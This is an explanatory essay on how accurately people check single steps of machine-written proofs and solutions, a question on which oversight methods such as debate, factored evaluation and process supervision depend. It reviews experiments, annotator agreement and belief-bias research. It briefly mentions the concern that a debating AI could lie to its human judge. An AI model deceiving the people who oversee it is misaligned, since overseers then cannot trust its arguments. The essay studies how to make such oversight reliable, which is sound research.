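# How reliably people can check a single step of a long machine-generated argument

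## What it means to check one step, and who relies on it

Checking a single step of an argument means deciding whether one claim follows from the claims it rests on. Teachers do this when they mark a proof, and programmers do it when they review a colleague's change to a program. Researchers who work on supervising artificial intelligence want to apply the same skill to proofs, explanations and programs written by language models, the systems behind chatbots. This work can be too long or too advanced for a person to check whole, so several oversight methods break it up and ask a person about one step. How much these methods can be trusted depends largely on how often people judge that step correctly.

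### One line of a short proof

Here is an attempt to prove that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 3, then the number itself is divisible by 3.

1. Let n be a whole number.
2. Suppose that 3 divides n², so that n² = 3x for some whole number x.
3. Since n² is n times n, n·n = 3x.
4. So 3 divides n·n.
5. Therefore 3 divides n.
6. So if 3 divides the square of a whole number, it divides the number too.

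A *step* is one inference, meaning a claim together with the earlier claims it rests on. In line 5, the claim is "3 divides n", and the word "therefore" refers back to line 4, the step's stated *premise*. In a *local check*, the checker judges only whether the claim follows from the stated premises, which for line 5 means whether 3 must divide n if it divides n·n. Someone else can check whether 3 does divide n·n.

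The answer is yes, but the proof gives no reason. The same step would fail for many other numbers. For example, 4 divides 6·6, which is 36, but does not divide 6. Line 5 holds because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product always divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. A general rule like this, which justifies the move from premises to conclusion, is the step's *warrant*. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, take the term from Toulmin's work on argument and point out that writers of proofs often leave the warrant out. The reader then has to notice that one is needed, work out which one the writer had in mind, and judge whether it holds.

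Professional mathematicians can disagree about whether an argument is valid. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight research mathematicians a five-line version of the same argument and told them that a student had written it. Five rejected it, two accepted it, and one gave some other answer. They presumably disagreed about the missing rule, since nearly everything else in the argument just rewrites the assumption. Accepting the argument is defensible because the rule is true and mathematicians routinely leave out well-known rules, but so is rejecting it, because the rule is most of what the student was supposed to prove.

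An *isolated step* is a step shown without the rest of its argument. Line 5 is isolated if a checker sees only line 4 ("3 divides n·n") and line 5 ("therefore 3 divides n"). A careful checker could fairly object that n might be the square root of 3, in which case 3 divides n·n but n is not a multiple of 3. Line 1 rules this out by making n a whole number, but the checker has not seen line 1.

A step's *context* is whatever lies outside it and affects its meaning or validity, such as definitions, assumptions and scope. Line 1 is part of the context of line 5. It is also one of line 5's *dependencies*, the earlier claims, definitions or values on which a step rests, whether or not the writer mentions them at that point. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses dependencies to define premises.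 The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that is enough on its own for a checker to verify sᵢ, but is no longer enough if any member is removed. For a checker who knows the rule about primes, lines 1 and 4 are the premises of line 5. Without line 1, the square root of 3 would be a counterexample, and without line 4, there would be nothing to infer line 5 from. The premises a writer states can therefore differ from those a step needs, even in a six-line proof, and a checker who receives only the stated ones may reject a valid step.

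### Whether it follows, whether it is true, whether it matters

Suppose someone squares 14 and gets 195 instead of 196. Since 195 is 3 times 65, they write that 3 divides 14·14, and therefore that 3 divides 14. That last step is as valid as line 5, with the same form and justification, but its conclusion is false because of the earlier mistake in the multiplication. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise. They distinguish it from a native error, where the fault lies in the step itself. A person who sees only the last step is right to pass it, since catching the earlier mistake is the job of whoever checks the multiplication.

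A step can also have a true premise and a true conclusion but no good rule leading from one to the other. An example is "4 divides 8·8, therefore 4 divides 8". The rule about squares that it would need fails for 6, since 4 divides 6·6 but not 6. A checker who knows that 4 divides 8 will find this step hard to fault, because it contains no false statement. On the textbook definition, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. By that standard every truth of arithmetic follows from any premise, so a checker of proofs has to ask about the warrant as well.

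A false step does not always affect the final result. Suppose the writer of the six-line proof had added, after line 2, that x must be odd. This is false, since x is 12 when n is 6, but no later line uses it, so the proof still establishes the theorem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which deals with worked solutions in physics, reminds checkers that a solution can reach the correct final answer and still contain a false step. How much such a step matters depends on what the reader wants from the solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports wrong final answers and faulty reasoning separately, and the two responded differently to training. Feedback on final answers alone was enough to get the answers right and required less labelling, but getting the reasoning right took feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it.

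These distinctions matter because people who label steps draw them differently. In the example with the bad multiplication, Mukherjee and colleagues would classify the claim that 3 divides 14 as an accumulation error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, would count it as incorrect because it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument. If the step had only restated the earlier claim, it could have counted as correct.

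Collections of labelled solutions also differ on whether a missing justification is an error. *LeanPRM* (2026), which describes a model that checks written proofs, puts its error label on the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, another such collection, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a true but unjustified step can be an error in *LeanPRM* and not in ProcessBench. At three successive points in training, the *LeanPRM* model raised a flag earlier than the ProcessBench label 158, 236 and then 379 times. Its developers suspect that this difference in rules causes most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they have not tested this directly. If they are right, many of those early flags are not mistakes about the mathematics. Readers therefore need to know what the checkers were asked to count as an error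 before they can interpret an accuracy figure for step checking.

### Why hand a person only one step

The alternative to checking one step is reading the whole argument, which is impractical for much machine output. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, write that language models increasingly give people arguments those people could not have produced, from multistep derivations to audits of long schedules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) argues more generally that the speed and complexity that make AI systems useful also make it impossible to inspect all of their work. In the standard thought experiment, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a person checks a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never seen.

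Someone who cannot follow a long argument as a whole might still be able to check one step of it. Checking single steps is appealing because an argument that goes from true assumptions to a false conclusion must contain at least one bad step. A person who could judge any step correctly could therefore, in principle, find the error without understanding the whole argument.

The difficulty is finding the bad step. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule against J requirements. If the schedule breaks one of them and the organiser tests a single requirement at random, the chance of catching the problem may be no better than 1/J, or 0.5 per cent with 200 requirements. Either something has to direct the checker to the bad step, as in debate, or people have to check a great many steps, as in factored evaluation and process supervision.

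Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems, each trained to win, take turns making short statements for their answers to a question, and a human *judge* decides which won. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one system claims that a long proof is wrong, it has to say where the first mistake is. The other defends that line, and the exchange narrows until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check.

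In *factored evaluation*, a different person checks each step of an argument, seeing only that step, and the argument is accepted only if every step passes. It is one application of factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought describes in *Factored Cognition* as breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. No participant needs to understand the whole argument, and none sees enough of it to do so.

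In *process supervision*, people label the individual steps of solutions that a model has written, and the labels are used to train a second model to score steps. The older practice, outcome supervision, scores only the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Its labelling rule combines the questions that the last few examples separated. To avoid a negative label, a step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in its context and easy to verify. To earn a positive label, it also had to make progress towards the solution. The rule is sensible for training a useful model, but it makes a negative label ambiguous, because the step may be false or may be true but too hard to verify.

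The three methods all assume that a person who looks at one step will usually judge it correctly, but they give that person very different amounts of context. The judge of a debate normally sees the whole exchange, a labeller in process supervision sees the solution up to the current step, and a participant in factored evaluation sees almost nothing. According to Zhang and colleagues, most research on verifying model output either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is correct. Their own work does neither, because people can struggle with checks that a computer could run with almost no computation.

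Irving and colleagues acknowledged from the start that "whether humans are sufficient judges is an empirical question". They worried in particular about a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge could follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge is still powerful, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and counting the score. In practice, they thought people might do worse under this restriction. They did not mind a method that fails by admitting ignorance, but said the result could be disastrous if a debater successfully lies to the judge.

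The assumption has not been tested much in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using in production this family of protocols, which researchers call scalable oversight. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and notes that the evidence for models that score individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and code.

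### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence on how people check steps comes from studies in which they read whole arguments, usually short proofs. Examples include Weber's study of eight mathematicians and Inglis and Alcock's study, which recorded the eye movements of students and mathematicians as they read. These studies are careful and fairly numerous, but they are limited as evidence about single steps because a reader can reach the correct verdict on an argument without correctly judging any step. Weber describes an earlier experiment in which thirteen mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

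Other evidence concerns *steps seen in place*, where a person judges one step with the preceding ones in view. The largest example is the set of labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for machine-written steps. But the researchers gave the labellers the correct final answer, because it can help people sort out their own misunderstandings. A judge in a real debate over an open question would not have that answer. Seeing the preceding steps lets a reader look up what n is, but the reader can also reach line 5 already half persuaded by lines 1 to 4.

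Factored evaluation depends entirely on people being able to check isolated steps, but this is where evidence is scarcest. The main experiment is by Ought (2020). Participants saw one step of an argument, along with quotations an opponent had chosen to undermine it, and judged how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence offered for it. At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. The arguments were all written by people, were about film reviews, and had no more than a handful of steps each.

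## Finding the faulty step: how accuracy is measured

Participants in Ought's experiment often disagreed about the same step, but disagreement alone does not show who was right. To measure accuracy, researchers need steps they already know to be sound or faulty, and a rule for scoring the answers. The choice of steps and the choice of scoring rule can each change the result a good deal.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

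A checker can pass a step or flag it. Passing a faulty step is a *false acceptance*, and flagging a sound one is a *false rejection*, or false alarm. *Detection* means noticing that an argument or step contains an error. *Localisation* is harder because the checker must identify the step where the error occurs. A reader who says that a proof is wrong but blames the wrong line has detected the error without localising it.

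The value of a flag also depends on the *base rate*, the share of steps shown to the checker that are faulty. Suppose a checker flags 80 per cent of faulty steps and 10 per cent of sound ones, and is given two piles of 1,000 steps each. In the first pile 90 per cent of the steps are faulty, and in the second only 2 per cent are.

| | First pile (90% faulty) | Second pile (2% faulty) |
|---|---|---|
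| Faulty steps | 900 | 20 |
| Faulty steps flagged | 720 | 16 |
| Sound steps flagged | 10 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98.6% | 14.0% |
| Share of passed steps that are faulty | 66.7% | 0.5% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 81.0% | 89.8% |

The checker is equally skilled in both cases. In the first pile almost every flag is right. In the second, about six flags in seven are false alarms, because 10 per cent of 980 sound steps is far more than 80 per cent of 20 faulty ones. For the steps that the checker passes, the pattern is reversed: two thirds of them are faulty in the first pile, but only 4 of 886 in the second. (The calculation assumes that the checker keeps the same two rates throughout, although people may check differently when errors are rare.)

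The overall accuracy in the last row does not show any of this. Someone who flags every step without reading it scores 90 per cent on the first pile, and someone who passes every step scores 98 per cent on the second, both higher than the checker in the table. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound steps passed and the share of faulty steps flagged. By that measure the checker scores 85 per cent on both piles, and someone who flags every step or passes every step scores 50 per cent.

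Researchers also use the same term for different rates. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-acceptance rate of 8.7 per cent for an automatic proof checker, meaning that 8.7 per cent of the proofs it accepted were faulty. The share of faulty proofs that the checker accepted, which measures how often it misses a faulty proof, is about 7 per cent, calculated from the paper's other figures. The two rates are close here because roughly half of the proofs were faulty. In the second pile above, they would be 0.5 per cent and 20 per cent respectively.

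An audit that examines only flagged solutions cannot measure a checker's detection rate. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, ran an automatic checker over 674,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and it flagged 53,700. Experts examined 50 of the flagged solutions and upheld 44 of the flags. This is good evidence of how far to trust a flag from this checker at this base rate, but it doesn't show how many faulty solutions were among the 620,300 that the checker passed.

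### Students checking short solutions

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well people find the faulty step in a worked solution. They recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and analysed the answers of 125, excluding those whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400. The problems were grade-school mathematics, such as finding the area of a bathroom from the number and size of its tiles, and each solution had four to seven steps. All the students had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so the content was well within their reach.

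Each student checked ten solutions. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a faulty unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact. Students pressed a button to mark each solution correct or incorrect. If they marked it incorrect, they typed the number of the faulty step. There was no time limit. Students could consult the whole solution, so the experiment tested how well they find a faulty step within its argument rather than how well they judge isolated steps.

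Each student saw one of four formats, assigned at random. The first was ordinary text. The other three added a side panel showing the problem and a summary of its quantities, gave each variable a consistent colour, and had buttons for stepping through the solution. One of these showed the steps as highlighted text, another as pseudocode (a simplified computer program), and the third as a graph with lines connecting each quantity to the ones computed from it.

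| Format | Right verdict | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students identified the faulty step 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with plain text. Random guessing among four to seven steps would be right 14 to 25 per cent of the time, so even the plain-text group was checking the reasoning.

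The verdicts are harder to interpret, because nine of every ten solutions were faulty. A student who called all ten incorrect would have scored 90 per cent, above the average in any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues call the 85.6 per cent an error detection rate in their abstract, but it combines the verdicts on nine faulty solutions with the verdict on one sound one. Each format also had only about 31 verdicts on sound solutions, too few to measure false rejection well. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought would be too tiring.

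The researchers also report identical test results for the verdicts, the localisation scores and the response times. To test whether the four groups differed, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which produces a number, H, that grows as the groups move apart. All three results are given as H = 13.12, with a p-value of 0.004. Three different sets of measurements would hardly ever give the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The response-time result is especially doubtful because the averages differ by less than seven seconds, individual times vary by about 40 seconds around them, and none of the comparisons between pairs of formats is significant.

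The case for the interactive formats therefore rests on the separate comparisons with plain text. All three formats did significantly better than plain text on both verdicts and localisation, though only narrowly so for highlighted text (p = 0.047 and 0.045) and more clearly for the graph (p = 0.003 and below 0.001). Even here, one test statistic is printed as 300.8, which is impossible because this statistic must be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may well be right, but someone should recompute the tests from the raw data.

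Even if the percentages are right, the graph itself may not be what helped. The three interactive formats shared the side panel, the summary and the colours, and their verdict scores did not differ significantly. Perhaps most of the benefit came from seeing the problem's quantities next to the step that used them.

### An experiment in which plain text did best

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of getting a model to set out its reasoning. People located errors best in the plainest format, an ordinary chain of thought, in which the model works through the problem step by step. In the other five, the model answered directly, produced several independent chains and took a majority vote, wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into subquestions, or adapted a stored template. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions,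 which averaged just under four steps. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining several pieces of information.

The study began with 64 people, mostly recruited through university classes, and 50 were included in the analysis. For the error-finding task, each participant received one problem with solutions in all six formats, in random order. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and the rest were sound. Participants could name a faulty step, say there was no error, or say they could not tell. They saw whole solutions, as in the other experiment.

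| Format | Faulty solutions flagged | Right step, when a step was named | Right step, out of all faulty solutions | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73.1% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65.2% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 57.7% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
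| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50.0% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44.4% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Detection was high in every format, but localisation was not. Across all six formats, participants flagged 163 of 173 faulty solutions (counting "I cannot determine" as a flag) and named the right step in 109. Not all of those 109 answers show an understanding of the error, since participants chose the right category of mistake in only 43 of them. In the plan format, none of the twelve who found the right step chose the right category, which suggests that the categories may have been unclear. Still, some students in the experiment Weber describes also rejected a flawed proof without a legitimate reason.

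Participants were also poor judges of which format helped them. The plan got the most votes for overall usefulness, 13 out of 50, although it produced one of the highest false-alarm rates. Subquestions got the most votes, also 13, for making it easiest to see where the reasoning had gone wrong, but they had the highest false-alarm rate of any format.

The samples are too small to support much of this ranking. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates, 7.7 and 20.8 per cent, differ by only three people. If the judgements are treated as independent, a standard exact test shows that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The gap in localisation between the chain of thought (21 of 22) and the template (12 of 23) would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tries, which is convincing even though these are the best and worst of six formats. But the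 chain of thought and the subquestions (19 of 21) are practically tied.

Plain text may have lost in one experiment and won in the other mainly because it was compared with different formats. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same solution in different ways. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the solutions themselves differed, because each format came from a different prompt and could vary in length, wording and detail. Neither team tested the other's formats, so it is quite possible that a coloured graph is easier to check than plain text, and plain text easier than a plan or a template.

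The scores are not directly comparable either. The 95.5 per cent for the chain of thought leaves out faulty solutions for which the participant named no step. Including them lowers it to 87.5 per cent (fourth column of the table). That is still well above the 66.1 per cent for plain text among Zhou's students, but Lim's participants had shorter solutions to check and saw the same problem solved up to six times. Anyone who noticed that two of the solutions disagreed had a strong hint about where to look.

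The test material differed somewhat between the six formats. The researchers planted errors in answers to the factual questions only for the subquestion and template formats, where they could do so cleanly, so the chain of thought was never tested on a faulty answer to a factual question. These questions came with about 156 words of text to read, four times as much as the arithmetic problems. Including these questions may have contributed to the template's poor result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people did well with subquestions on the same mixture of problems.

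Both experiments also used very short solutions. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) concerns reasoning traces of dozens to over a hundred steps, and reports a survey of nine experienced users who had just tried to find the errors in an example. Several complained about length and repetition, and four said they could not trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that showing how steps connect could matter more in a long trace than in a four-step solution, where a reader can look back.

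### Planted errors and natural ones

The researchers planted the errors in both experiments, so they knew exactly which step was wrong. Lim and colleagues also checked by hand that each faulty solution contained exactly one intended error. Researchers seldom have this certainty with real machine output.

A disadvantage of planting errors is that they can leave traces. Suppose an experimenter takes a correct solution and changes only 14·14 = 196 to 14·14 = 195. If the next line still uses 196, a reader can catch the error simply by noticing that the numbers don't match. A model that makes this mistake by itself will usually carry on with 195. The experimenter can recalculate the later lines to hide the change, but then several lines contain false values, and the scorer needs a rule for which of them count as faulty.

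Natural errors may also be of a different kind. Pandit and colleagues studied only errors that models had made themselves. They took recent mathematics olympiad problems and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. In one, Gemini showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. A reader could check every number in those passages and find nothing wrong. To catch either error, the reader has to notice that something is missing, like the rule about primes in line 5 of the proof about multiples of 3.

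People probably find such errors harder to spot than a wrong multiplication, though none of these teams tested the same people on both kinds. The students' scores are therefore best read as results for conspicuous errors in easy material. Researchers who study natural errors also have no certain answer key, so they have to rely on experts to locate the fault.

### How often two experts name the same step

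Fang and colleagues had experts check a sample of machine-written answers to university-level problems, mostly proofs, in six fields including topology and probability. One annotator labelled 600 answers, and a second independently labelled 180 of them. Annotators had a doctorate in mathematics or a comparable qualification, in a suitable field. Each had the problem, a reference solution and the complete answer, which was divided into numbered steps of up to a paragraph each. They recorded whether the answer was acceptable and, if not, where the first substantive error occurred.

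The two annotators gave the same verdict on 89.4 per cent of the 180 answers. If they had accepted and rejected answers at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 54 per cent of the time. Fang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, of 0.77, which means that the annotators covered a little over three quarters of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

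The two annotators agreed much less often about where the error was. When both rejected an answer, they named the same first faulty step in 52.8 per cent of cases and came within one step of each other in 76.9 per cent. These figures are fairly uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 43 to 62 and 69 to 84 per cent. The paper does not give the number of answers that both rejected, but the percentages would fit 57 and 83 out of 108.

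*Agreement* is how often two checkers give the same answer, while *accuracy* is how often a checker gives the right one. Two annotators can agree and both be wrong, so high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, but low agreement does limit their average accuracy. If every faulty proof has exactly one first faulty step, at most one annotator can be right when they name different steps. Even if they were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy at localisation could be no higher than 76.4 per cent, which is the 52.8 per cent on which they agreed plus half of the remaining 47.2. By the same reasoning, their average accuracy on verdicts could be no higher than 94.7 per cent.

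The students who used a graph named the right step 85.2 per cent of the time, which is above this ceiling for the experts. But the students checked grade-school arithmetic with planted errors, while the experts checked university mathematics with natural ones, so the higher score does not mean the students are better at checking proofs. A localisation score means little without a description of the material.

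A proof may also have no single first faulty step. Suppose step 3 introduces a number x without saying that it is not zero, and step 4 divides by x. One annotator may blame step 3 for the missing condition and another may blame step 4 for the division, though both understand the problem. Such differences could explain many of the 24 per cent of cases in which the annotators were exactly one step apart. They are a less convincing explanation for the 23 per cent in which the annotators were further apart. In those cases, one annotator may have missed an error that the other saw, or thought it too minor to count.

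### How labelling rules shape the answer key

To settle such disagreements, Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators to label every step of the 200 solutions, with an initial grading and three rounds of review for each solution. Of the annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took them 90 minutes on average, compared with about a minute for Zhou's students. Pandit's annotators averaged nearly ten minutes per step and took up to four hours on a single solution.

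The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. These aids probably make their labels much more reliable than one person's first impression, but they also mean the labels are little evidence of what an unaided person would notice in a step. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed before the reviews, so there is no figure to compare with the 52.8 per cent.

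The annotators' instructions settle several questions on which competent people could differ. If a proof omits a case, no line contains the fault, so the annotators mark the final conclusion as incorrect. If a solution says that a second case follows by a similar argument, they have to check that it does. If a step relies on an earlier incorrect step, they mark it as incorrect too, even if its own reasoning is sound. The instructions give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, even though 3 + 5 is 8.

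This last rule conflicts with a local check, in which the second sum should pass. Passing it would be correct, but would count as a false acceptance under these labels. They suit an examiner who wants to know which parts of a solution deserve credit, but would be unfair to participants in factored evaluation.

The rule also has a large effect on the base rate. The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect, which is 42 per cent. Other percentages in the paper imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least one incorrect step. If the annotators had marked only the first error in each solution, there would be 158 faulty steps, or 8.5 per cent. For a checker who flags 80 per cent of faulty steps and 10 per cent of sound ones, 85 per cent of flags would be right at the higher base rate and 43 per cent at the lower one. The solutions are the same in both cases. (The number of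 steps with a fault of their own lies somewhere in between, since one solution can contain several unrelated errors.)

Wu and colleagues label only the first error, since the steps after it rest on a false premise. Their collection has more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions, including a test set of about 2,200 called OPV-Bench. The experts read summaries of the models' reasoning that leave out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations, which makes labelling much cheaper. But a summary can introduce errors. In the audit of 50 flagged solutions, the experts overturned six flags, and two of those were on correct solutions whose summaries had created gaps in the logic.

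Wu and colleagues ran their automatic checker on each candidate solution several times and sent the experts mainly those on which its answers varied most. This improves the checker efficiently because the experts spend their time on cases that are difficult for it. As a result, though, the share of faulty solutions in the collection may differ from the share in ordinary machine output.

They then score answers in three ways. The strictest requires the exact step, the next also accepts a neighbouring step, and the loosest accepts any flag on a faulty solution. On OPV-Bench, without access to the correct answers, their own checker scores 71.9, 78.2 and 83.1 per cent under the three rules. The choice of rule therefore changes the same checker's score by up to 11.2 percentage points.

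For one stage of training, Wu and colleagues also removed solutions with obvious errors and those so ambiguous that even experts struggled with them. This is reasonable when training a model, because a model can learn errors from unreliable labels. But removing ambiguous cases from a test of human accuracy would make people look more accurate than they are. Suppose a test included only those of the 180 answers in Fang's audit on which the two annotators agreed. It would exclude about a tenth of the answers. If it also required the annotators to have named the same first faulty step, it would exclude nearly half of the answers that both had rejected. Both annotators would then score 100 per cent against the remaining labels.

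## Steps that need no context: judging a bare deduction

Experts can disagree about where a long proof goes wrong, but logic settles whether some short arguments are valid. If every premise is on the page and the checker only has to say whether the conclusion follows, there is nothing to look up and the correct answer is certain. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for over a century. No local check should be easier, yet people make more mistakes than one might expect.

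### From one premise to two

People rarely make mistakes when a deduction has one premise and a simple form. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked nearly a thousand people in Britain, recruited online, to complete one sentence each. For example, "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" could be completed with "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Almost all chose correctly. It made little difference whether the right answer was true of the real world, false, or about invented things such as vuffs and feps.

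Deductions from two premises are much harder to judge. A *syllogism* draws a conclusion from two statements about all, some or none of a group. For example, all flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. This argument is invalid, though many people call it valid. The same reasoning would show that all cats are birds, because all birds have legs and all cats have legs. The argument about roses seems better only because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises.

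Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) made the classic measurements in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They wrote valid and invalid arguments, each with either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion, and usually placed the premises in a short prose passage. One invalid argument was roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The researchers told students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

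| Share of students who accepted the argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The third row gives the false-acceptance rate for believable conclusions. In the first experiment, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable, so their verdicts didn't help tell the two apart. Lampinen and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 90 per cent, but that figure fits only the first experiment, in which 24 students judged one such argument each. A better estimate is two thirds, which is still worse than the half that would be accepted by tossing a coin.

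In the second experiment, one group of 16 people saw only the premises and the conclusion, with no surrounding prose, which makes their results especially relevant to factored evaluation. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The figure for invalid arguments with believable conclusions is uncertain, because one table in the paper gives 44 per cent and another implies 63. With either figure, removing the distracting text did not eliminate the bias.

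Later studies confirm that belief interferes, though not always so strongly. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, people judged 70 per cent of syllogisms correctly when the content was believable and 63 per cent when it was not. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms and found the same main effect as in 1983, a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

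How often people judge a deduction correctly also depends on its form. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), the vast majority of people draw a wrong conclusion from some syllogisms. There are 512 possible syllogisms, of which 27 are valid, but 21 of the 22 studies in the largest meta-analysis of belief bias drew on only 16 forms. Error rates from these studies therefore do not measure how often people err in deduction generally.

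### Poorer reasoning or a lower threshold

Psychologists disagree about whether believing a conclusion makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or only makes them more inclined to say "valid".

*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains signal detection theory, the model researchers use to separate these possibilities. Each argument strikes the reader as more or less strong, and valid arguments seem stronger on average. The reader says "valid" if an argument seems stronger than a personal threshold. *Sensitivity* is how much stronger the average valid argument seems than the average invalid one. *Response bias* is where the reader puts the threshold.

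Comparing acceptance rates directly can confuse a change in threshold with a change in sensitivity. Suppose a reader accepts 84 per cent of valid arguments and 50 per cent of invalid ones. If the reader becomes more willing to accept arguments in general, but remains just as good at telling valid from invalid ones, the rates might rise to 98 and 84 per cent. The gap would then shrink from 34 percentage points to 14.

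In the third of the 1983 experiments, the gap was 24 points for believable conclusions and 47 for unbelievable ones. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations. One is that people check the logic only if they dislike the conclusion, and the other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Both assume that the pattern reflects a real difference in reasoning. The 1983 figures still suggest such a difference after conversion to the signal detection scale, where sensitivity is about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But those figures pool the answers of only 32 students, and pooling people who differ can distort the result.

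Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allows for differences between people, arguments and studies. Their results suggest that a conclusion's believability mostly shifts people's threshold for calling an argument valid. On average, it made almost no difference to how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The estimates imply that someone with a neutral threshold would judge about 67 per cent of arguments correctly when the conclusion is believable and 68 per cent when it is not.

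The claim that belief only moves the threshold is probably too simple, however, because the average hides a difference between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Trippas and colleagues compared those who solved at least one problem with those who solved none. With a neutral threshold, the more reflective group would be right about 75 per cent of the time on unbelievable conclusions and 68 per cent on believable ones, while the other group would be right about 60 and 61 per cent of the time. Difficulty may matter as well. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

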